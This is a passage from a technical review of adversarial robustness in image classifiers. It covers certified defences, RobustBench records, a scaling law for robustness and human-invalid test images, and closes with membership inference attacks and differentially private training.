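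When Habibi and colleagues let the oscillators move in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They conjecture that the extra dimensions let perturbations avoid the pull of neighbouring oscillators. But the four-dimensional network may simply have gradients that are more useful to an attacker. An attacker could test this by building adversarial examples on the four-dimensional network and trying them on the two-dimensional one, much as Zhang and colleagues did when they removed CrossMax. If the defence still kept around 70% accuracy, it would be a much more serious rival to adversarial training.

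## Defences that come with a proof

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but some defences provide a mathematical proof for part of the test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. An image without a proof counts as a failure, even though it may be robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

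$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network whose proven lower bound on robust accuracy is close to the upper bound found by attacks. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, proofs guarantee that this five-layer network classifies 32.24% of the test images correctly, and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 32.64%. Only 40 of the 10,000 images are undecided, so no future attack can lower the accuracy by more than another 0.4 points. But the network ranks 92nd of 99 on RobustBench, and its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%.

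These proofs show that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a classifier can be confidently wrong about an image and provably give the same wrong answer on every nearby image. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the classifier gets right.

Exact verification can take far too long to prove that an adversarially trained network is robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) ran a leading verification program on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the program didn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images. Most certified defences therefore either train a network to make proofs easier or change how it classifies.

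### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation calculates how far each number inside the network can move. For the input (0.5, 0.3) with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the first value is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second is between 0.2 and 0.4. If the network's first layer computes their sum and difference, the sum is between 0.6 and 1.0, and the difference is between 0 and 0.4. If the second layer adds these two results, the total is between 0.6 and 1.4. For a classifier that answers "cat" whenever the total is above 0.5, this proves that no allowed perturbation changes the answer.

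The bounds are wider than necessary. Adding the sum and the difference gives twice the first input, which is really between 0.8 and 1.2. The sum is lowest when the second input is 0.2 and the difference is lowest when it is 0.4, but the method ignores that the second input can't be both at once. If the threshold were 0.7, the classifier would still be robust, but the bounds would be too wide to prove it. This error grows with the depth of the network.

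To get useful bounds, developers train on the worst loss that the intervals allow. This is an upper bound on the true worst loss, whereas the PGD loss in adversarial training is a lower bound. Training with tighter bounds than those from intervals has given worse results, possibly because tighter bounds make the loss harder to optimise.

Recent methods combine the two kinds of training. Melis and colleagues train a "student" network with the same design as an adversarially trained "teacher". Their loss combines the interval loss with a term that pushes the student's output on a perturbed image towards the teacher's output on the original. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

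| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's accuracy is about five points lower under attack and almost 20 points lower on clean inputs, but its robust accuracy is known to within a point. Training with intervals alone gives 48.51% clean and 35.28% certified accuracy, so the more elaborate method mainly improves clean accuracy.

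### Lipschitz limits

A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. A classifier outputs a list of scores, and its margin here is the gap between the two highest scores.

Suppose the margin is 1.2. The smallest change to the scores that closes the gap lowers the top score by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.6. The ℓ2 size of this change is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85. If L is 1, the attacker has to move the image by at least 0.85 to move the scores that far, so every smaller perturbation is harmless. In general, the safe radius under ℓ2 is

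$$r = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

For a network with a known L, this takes a single run of the classifier.

Most ordinary image networks have a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper limit that is usually far too high. If each of 20 layers could double a distance, the limit would be about a million, and a margin of 1.2 would give a safe radius of less than 0.000001.

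A large margin alone doesn't make a network robust. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero. On the same image, a network with a Lipschitz limit has a certified radius of about 0.24.

Developers therefore build networks from layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Many of these layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The training loss also has to reward large margins, because otherwise the certified radii are valid but close to zero.

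### LipNeXt

Networks with a Lipschitz limit used to be small and did badly on ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) introduced *LipNeXt*, a design that scales to two billion weights.

Many earlier methods calculated each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers, which made training slow. Hu and colleagues update the orthogonal matrix directly by multiplying it by a small rotation, so it stays orthogonal. To save time, they approximate the rotation, and they correct the accumulated error once per epoch.

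Hu and colleagues also replace convolutions, which most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Removing the shifts lowered the clean accuracy of a version with 256 million weights from 85.0% to 62.2%.

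The table shows LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

| Weights | Synthetic training images | Clean | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
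| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without synthetic images, the larger network had lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training set raised the 256-million-weight network's certified accuracy by 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three radii.

LipNeXt's new design contributed less. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes BRONet, an earlier network that builds orthogonal layers in another way. A network with such layers, using 68 million weights and synthetic images, reached 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% at the three radii. LipNeXt with 256 million weights is less than a point better at each radius. Its main advantage is that it can be scaled up further.

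Hu and colleagues trained two networks on ImageNet without synthetic images, each with two billion weights and a different target radius. The network for a radius of 0.14 has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. At a radius of 1, the figures are 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, up from 14.2% certified accuracy for an earlier Lipschitz network.

### Randomized smoothing

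Randomized smoothing can turn any classifier into one with a certificate. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the most common answer. If a noisy copy gets that answer with probability p, which must be above one half, the safe ℓ2 radius is

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

A normally distributed value has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so for p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64.

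The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary with every wrong answer on the far side. If 10% of the noisy copies fall beyond it, the boundary is 0.64 from the image. When the attacker moves the image 0.64 towards the boundary, half of the copies land on each side and the vote is tied. For any other arrangement of the wrong answers, the attacker must move the image at least as far.

The defender can only estimate p, and a useful estimate takes many runs of the classifier. Even if 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.933, which limits the radius to 0.75 when σ = 0.5. If 10,000 copies all agree, the radius can reach 1.60.

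Hu and colleagues report that smoothing usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image, and that most evaluations use at most 1,000 images. They also consider it unsuitable for security-critical uses because a certificate can be false, usually with a probability below 0.1%. The amount of computation seems the more serious problem, since a defender is rarely 99.9% sure that an attacker will stay within the perturbation budget.

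Smoothing nevertheless gives strong results on large images. In an ImageNet comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), only methods that use diffusion models did better than the paper's own method, which was 9 to 12 times faster than they were.

### Comparing certificates under different norms

LipNeXt's 81.7% certified accuracy is not directly comparable with the 73.71% that the best adversarially trained network keeps under AutoAttack, because the two figures are for different sizes of change to the image. LipNeXt's figure is for an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. The other is for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets an attacker move a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74, more than four times the largest radius in LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values equally, a radius of 0.14 allows a change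 of only about 0.65 of a brightness step per value, less than an ordinary image file can record.

An ℓ2 certificate covers an ℓ∞ budget if its radius is large enough to contain every allowed change. A budget of 2/255 requires a radius of about 0.43. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses this conversion and reports 71.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with smoothing. Melis and colleagues reach 65.08% at the same budget, but their certificates are deterministic. *CTBENCH* (2024) found deterministic methods ahead of smoothing at both 2/255 and 8/255, but it used a different smoothing method.

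The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 seems to be 41.78%, with 54.75% clean accuracy. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues reported it in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023). They used ten million synthetic images to train SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz limit designed for the ℓ∞ norm. SortNet's previous best without synthetic images was 40.39%, which is still the highest figure in a 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also calls Lipschitz methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for this budget.

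### Proof or accuracy

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) write in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that people often prefer adversarial training to provable defences because it gives more accurate models that resist all known attacks. They compare this with cryptography, where people rely on the cipher AES and the hash function SHA-3 without a proof of security, although there are schemes with proofs that need much more computation.

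The comparison with AES makes adversarial training look stronger than it is. No known attack breaks AES in practice, but known attacks reduce the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the best adversarially trained network from 93.68% to 73.71%.

Altstidl and colleagues argue for proofs because proofs also protect against future attacks. This is a strong argument against most defences without proofs, but a weaker one against adversarial training, whose measured robustness has held up much better. At 8/255, a new attack would have to lower the best adversarially trained network's accuracy by another 32 points to reduce it to SortNet's certified accuracy. SortNet also misclassifies 45% of images even without an attack. For a developer who wants the most correct answers at this budget, adversarial training is the better choice.

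The case for proofs is stronger when someone has to decide whether to trust a particular answer. Suppose a system receives an image that an attacker may have altered. If the certified radius around that image is at least as large as the attacker's budget, the classifier must give the original image the same label, so the attacker hasn't changed the answer. The system can act on that answer and send images without a large enough certified radius to a person. The answer may still be wrong, but an adversarially trained network can't provide this guarantee.

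Requiring a proof also lowers accuracy less when the budget is small. The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 has 92.7% clean accuracy, only a point below the best adversarially trained network. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42, so it can't be more than 55.8% at the leaderboard's ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in a widely known program for Lipschitz certificates. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. One common way of estimating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Rounding can also invalidate a proof about exact numbers, a problem that *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point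 Execution* (2026) addresses. Brau and colleagues note that because LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, the validity of its limit depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. Attacks are a useful check on such programs, because one adversarial example within a certified radius proves the certificate wrong.

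## How robust the best adversarially trained models are

The best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard is almost 30 percentage points more accurate under AutoAttack than the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. The table lists the main improvements between the two, with RobustBench figures at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Year | Weights | Clean | Robust | Main change |
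|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 46 million | 87.14% | 44.04% | PGD training |
| 2019 | 46 million | 84.92% | 53.08% | TRADES loss |
| 2019 | 36 million | 89.69% | 59.53% | Extra photographs |
| 2020 | 267 million | 91.10% | 65.87% | Extra photographs, much larger network |
| 2021 | 267 million | 92.23% | 66.56% | Extra photographs, new data augmentation |
| 2023 | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic images |
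| 2023 | 267 million | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic images, adjusted network design |
| 2024 | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images, larger network |

All of these are WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks with unusually wide layers, or close variants.

### Where the gains came from

Training on extra photographs made the biggest difference at first. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), it raised the robust accuracy of one 267-million-weight design from 57.14% to 65.87%.

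Since 2021, synthetic images have largely replaced the extra photographs. After learning from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, a diffusion model can produce any number of new images in the same style. RobustBench doesn't count these as extra data. A 267-million-weight network trained with a million of them reached 64.20% in 2021. Another network reached 66.10% with 100 million, almost as much as with real photographs. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reported 70.69% for a network of the same size with only 50 million images, so the quality of the images probably matters at least as much as their number.

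Wu, Song and colleagues measured the effect of synthetic images more directly in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They trained the same 85-million-weight network on different mixtures of real and synthetic images and tested it with 40-step PGD. Trained only on CIFAR-10's own photographs, it had 77.16% accuracy on clean images and 56.85% under attack. Trained on nine synthetic images for every real one, it had 94.40% and 73.77%. Training on synthetic images alone worked almost as well. The effect would probably be smaller for a WideResNet, because vision transformers like this one need more data.

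A generator can help this much even though it was trained on the same 50,000 photographs, probably because a network is much less prone to robust overfitting when it trains on tens of millions of different images. Wu and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 epochs and kept the final network, without early stopping.

Larger networks also tend to be more robust. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports results for three networks trained with 100 million synthetic images. The network with 11 million weights reached 58.50% accuracy under attack, the one with 36 million reached 63.38%, and the one with 267 million reached 66.10%.

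Data augmentation, which alters or combines training images to add variety, improved robust accuracy less. The 2021 network in the table used a method that pastes part of one image onto another, and scored only 0.7 points higher than the 2020 network.

All of the top 20 entries in the April 2026 table depend on adversarial training. Fifteen are adversarially trained networks used without modification, and the other five add something to such a network. Two of the five add MeanSparse, and their corrected scores are lower than those of the networks they modify. One adds the stable neural ODE layer, and two combine a robust network with an ordinary one to raise clean accuracy. The leaderboard's rules exclude purification, so the table can't be used to compare it with adversarial training, but none of the other methods the rules allow has come close to the top.

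### Records outside the leaderboard

The leaderboard's record was unchanged in a later copy of Croce and colleagues' model list, dated 22 May 2026. The list contains only submitted networks, and higher figures have appeared elsewhere. The table gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

| Test | Best on RobustBench | Best published elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68%, 73.71% | 95.76%, 74.97% |
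| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54%, 84.97% | 97.00%, 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22%, 42.66% | 82.45%, 44.07% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62%, 59.68% | 83.9%, 71.0% |

The higher figures for the CIFAR collections come from Wu and colleagues, though one of their tables gives 74.94% instead of 74.97%. The ImageNet figure comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Nobody seems to have published an independent test of these networks, although Wang and Li have released the weights of theirs. The AutoAttack scores of adversarially trained networks without added components have rarely needed large corrections, so the true CIFAR-10 record has probably been about 75% since 2025.

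No higher figure from 2026 seems to have proved correct. Oscillatory predictive learning's reported 76.63% has already fallen to 70.59%. Much of the year's work on adversarial training itself uses small networks such as ResNet-18, for which Pan's 50.45% is a strong result. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still ranked MeanSparse networks first on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it used their uncorrected scores.

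The ImageNet record required far more data than the others. Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion weights on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. The web images have no class labels, so the network learned to match each perturbed image with its caption. To save computation, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on 84-by-84-pixel images with a two-step attack, then trained briefly on larger images with a three-step attack. They estimate that using large images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

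Larger networks helped much more when the dataset was also larger. On ImageNet's own 1.3 million training images, doubling the size of a network raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 54.7% to 54.9%. After Wang and colleagues added 13 million images, the same doubling raised accuracy from 58.3% to 60.5%. With DataComp-1B, the larger network reached 68.2%.

The billion-weight network also resists kinds of change it never trained on. It keeps 70.4% accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 2 and 46.7% under an ℓ1 budget of 75. These figures are 14 and 13 points higher than the previous best for networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Scale therefore seems to reduce the weakness of smaller networks under other norms, though accuracy is still much lower under ℓ1 than under ℓ2.

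### Transformers and convolutional networks

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch use information from all the others, whereas a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels. Transformers usually need more data, and the best one in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, from 2022, has a robust accuracy of only 57.58%.

Wu and colleagues closed this gap by training on the same 50 million synthetic images as the 2023 WideResNet. After 2,000 epochs, their transformer with 85 million weights reached 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for the WideResNet, which has three times as many weights. They also used a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, but this doesn't explain the result, because a smaller WideResNet gained only 0.1 points from the same optimiser.

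Long training contributed more to their record than the new design did. Their largest transformer, with 302 million weights, reached 72.17% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs and about 75% after 10,000. The record WideResNet of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% after equally long training on six times as many different images. The transformer's lead of just over a point is based on one training run of each model, but its clean accuracy is also two points higher.

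On ImageNet, whether convolutional networks or transformers are more robust depends on the amount of training data. Wang and colleagues found that a convolutional network did slightly better than a transformer of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone, with 54.2% accuracy under PGD compared with 52.5%. When they added 400 million web images and used larger networks, the transformer did better, with 62.2% compared with 58.5%.

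### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more images would eventually solve CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators, and each network saw almost every image only once. Including one run on 300 million images, they trained 233 combinations of network and dataset.

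They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and 0 means a perfect match. The best generator had an FID of 1.65. To get worse images, they ran a good diffusion model with fewer denoising steps, which raised its FID from 1.82 with 20 steps to 35.54 with five.

They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With their constants filled in, it is

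$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and F is the FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither a larger network nor a larger dataset can lower. Worse images raise this floor and reduce how much of the loss a larger dataset can remove.

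Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the constants to results from four of the generators, and the formula then predicted the results for two others well. It didn't fit the generator with the worst images, which needed a more complicated formula.

Take the largest of the eight networks, with 316 million weights, and 100 million images from the best generator. The three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, so the predicted loss is 0.73. A second fit converts loss to accuracy:

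$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The result is 71% under 40-step PGD, which usually gives a figure about a point higher than AutoAttack. Ten times as many weights and ten times as many images would take about 100 times the computation and raise accuracy to only 76%. With no limit on network size or on the number of images of the same quality, the first two terms vanish and accuracy levels off at 84%. Perfect images would lower the floor to 0.48, or about 90% accuracy, which is the plateau that Bartoldson and colleagues predict for current methods.

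The formula also implied that earlier networks were too large for their datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a smaller network on more images. It was less than a third the size of the 2023 network that had reached 70.69%, and it reached 71.59% with the same amount of training computation.

The record-setting network has 366 million weights. It was trained on 300 million different synthetic images, some of them used twice, with one real photograph mixed in for every seven synthetic images. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

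They estimate that even with perfect images, reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024. That is several hundred million times the computation used to set the record.

The exact number is very uncertain because the curve is almost flat by then. By the same formula, 10²⁵ operations with perfect images would give about 86%, and 100,000 times as many would add only about three points. A small error in the plateau or in the estimate of human accuracy could therefore change the answer by several powers of ten. Whatever the exact number, scaling up current methods would be an impractical way to reach human accuracy.

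### Images that no longer fit their labels

A plateau below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong or that some test images have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members classified the attacked version of each image and later the original, and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

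The three people got an average of about 64% of the attacked images right, 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 got 44% of the 2,629 images right, which gives 85.31% by the same calculation.

People sometimes guess correctly without recognising anything, so Bartoldson and colleagues used a stricter test to decide which images were still valid. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people chose its original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set.

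In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The attack had added features of another class, such as a bird or a dog, to these images. The other invalid images were too ambiguous for people to recognise the labelled object.

Contrary to the usual assumption, then, a change within 8/255 can alter what the image shows for between 7% and 10% of the images in this test. The benchmark still scores these images against their original labels, so if a photograph of a horse is changed until people see a dog, a classifier that outputs "dog" is marked wrong. A score of 100% is therefore the wrong target, because a classifier could reach it only by labeling some images differently from how people would.

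Removing the invalid images raises the record network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the network is about 17 points behind people either way. Invalid images keep the score from reasonably reaching 100%, but most of the gap between the best network and a person has other causes.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes the same problem for another defence, Ensemble everything everywhere. When a perturbation within 8/255 fooled this defence, it "not infrequently" also changed what people saw. The note gives no count of these cases, so it supports the finding but doesn't make the estimate more precise.

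Invalid images may be a problem in training too. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse that the 10-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training teaches the network to call this image a horse. They suggest removing invalid images from training as well as from the benchmark, but they didn't test whether this helps.

### Robust networks and human vision

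A newer experiment shows large differences between how robust networks and people categorize images, although the deceptive images might suggest that the two are roughly alike. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. For example, one network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

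Each of the four networks matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. These scores are less damning than they sound, because the two networks being compared always give opposite answers. A person who agrees with one disagrees with the other, so the average over all four has to be about 50%. The result does show that none of the four was consistently the one that agreed with people.

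A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that weren't used to make the pictures. These networks matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures are deliberately difficult, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. Still, a network could reach human accuracy on the benchmark and categorize things quite differently from people.

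### How firm the plateau is

The human study had only three participants, all of whom worked on the project and already knew the dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and have put some of the images into an online quiz so that others can add to the estimate. No larger study of the same images seems to have appeared.

The 90.46% figure also isn't the robust accuracy of people, because the attack searched for images that would fool one network, and people saw only the images it found. Someone who could search for images that fool people would probably find some among the other 7,371. The share of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more easily, so attacking a better network could produce more invalid images and lower the human score.

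However, a network could exceed 90%, because a perturbed image may still contain traces of the original that the network can use but people can't see. A network that scored 95% this way would beat people on the benchmark, but it would label some pictures "horse" that people would call dogs.

Bartoldson and colleagues treat the match between the predicted plateau and the human score as support for both. It is striking, but some of it may be luck. The plateau is an extrapolation to infinitely large networks and perfect images, and the human score is the average of three people on images that fooled one particular network. Their more complicated formula has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the same conversion would put the plateau at about 87%.

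Nobody seems to have challenged the plateau directly. Wu and colleagues' transformers did better than the record WideResNet despite being trained on fewer distinct images of slightly lower quality, which suggests that the constants in Bartoldson and colleagues' law depend on the network design. Bartoldson and colleagues had said that the law needed testing on other designs and datasets. But 75% accuracy is still far too low to show whether transformers would level off at a different point.

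Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation on ImageNet, even with more than a billion images. But they used a different dataset and a smaller budget, and 71% may be too early on the curve for a plateau to show. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that for CIFAR-10 networks with a Lipschitz limit, the benefit of adding generated images eventually fades unless the network also grows. It suggests that the images' lower quality may be part of the reason, which fits the quality term in the formula. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which studies text models, likewise summarises the image research as showing that scale alone is not a full solution.

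## Why privacy defences are reported as a trade-off instead

RobustBench ranks classifiers by one number, their robust accuracy. Researchers who test privacy defences report both how much a model reveals about its training data and how accurate it is, because an attacker can extract private information from a model without causing any wrong answers.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attack that guesses whether a record the attacker already has, such as a photograph or a blood test, was in a model's training data. The answer alone can harm the person the record describes. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on pictures from a database of criminals, where membership exposes a person's criminal history. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model trained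 on cancer patients' blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work, where membership reveals that a person has cancer.

The attack is possible because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on. In the simplest version, the attacker picks a confidence level and calls every record above it a member of the training set. This works badly because a network will be confident about an easy photograph whether or not the photograph was in its training set.

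In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which judges each record separately. The attacker trains many networks, called shadow models, some with the record and some without it. If a network gives the record's label a probability of p, its score is log(p/(1 − p)). The attacker fits one normal curve to the scores of the networks that trained on the record and another to the scores of those that didn't. The attack then compares how likely the target network's score s is under each curve:

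$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Suppose the record is an odd photograph of a boat on land. Shadow models that were not trained on it have an average score of −2 (a probability of 0.12 for "ship"), and those that were have an average score of 3 (a probability of 0.95). Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the target network gives "ship" a probability of 0.9, its score is 2.2, which is about 4,900 times as likely if the network was trained on the photograph as if it was not. For an ordinary picture of a truck, the two averages might be 4.6 and 5.3. A target score of 5 is then only 1.04 times as likely for a member. An attacker can therefore infer membership for the boat but not for the truck, even though the network is more confident about the truck.

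Carlini and colleagues changed how researchers measure the success of attacks that try to identify a model's training records. Given 10,000 training records and 10,000 others, an attack that identifies 20 training records with certainty and guesses at random on the rest is right 50.05% of the time on average. That is barely better than chance, even though 20 people have lost their privacy.

They proposed reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. The evaluator sets the attack's threshold so that the false-positive rate is at most, say, 0.1%. In the example, that limit allows the attack to mislabel 10 non-members. If its true-positive rate is 4%, it also labels 400 members correctly, so about 98% of the records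 it labels as members were in the training data. Random guessing at the same false-positive rate would label 10 members and 10 non-members as members.

### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy is a guarantee that limits how much any single training record can change what a training procedure outputs. A randomised procedure M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

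$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The δ is an allowance for failure, which researchers usually set well below 1 divided by the number of records.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let D contain the target record and D′ not contain it, and let S be all the models for which an attack answers "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

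$$\text{TPR} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

The table shows the resulting limits for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a δ of 10⁻⁵. For ε = 8, the tighter limit comes from applying the definition to the answer "not a member".

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

These limits hold for every record and every attack, including attacks not yet invented. But at ε = 8, the guarantee no longer rules out an almost perfect attack.

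The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) set out the version that later work builds on. Each training step goes like this:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights separately for each example.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shortening it to a fixed length C if it is longer than that.
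4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise whose standard deviation is proportional to C.
5. Use the noisy total to update the weights.

With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. Adding or removing one example, however unusual, can therefore change the total by a length of at most 1, and the noise helps to hide that change.

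The noise also hides some of what the network should learn. If a network has a million weights and each gets noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000. Matching that length would take a thousand gradients, each clipped to length 1, all pointing in the same direction.

Every training step uses the data again, so the developer also needs a method of adding up the privacy loss, called an accountant. With a better accountant, the developer can prove a smaller ε for the same training run, so a published ε can fall even if the model hasn't changed. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) says the accountant from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* made it possible to prove values of ε below 10 for an existing algorithm, and that later work improved the analysis further.

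### What a privacy report looks like

A typical report plots accuracy against either ε or the success of an attack. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that DP-SGD reaches 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1 and no outside data. At a looser ε of 8, the best ImageNet accuracy that *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) lists is 39.2%. On CIFAR-10 at the same ε, a network pretrained on ImageNet without privacy protection reached up to 93.75%, compared with 97.20% when the CIFAR-10 training was not private either.

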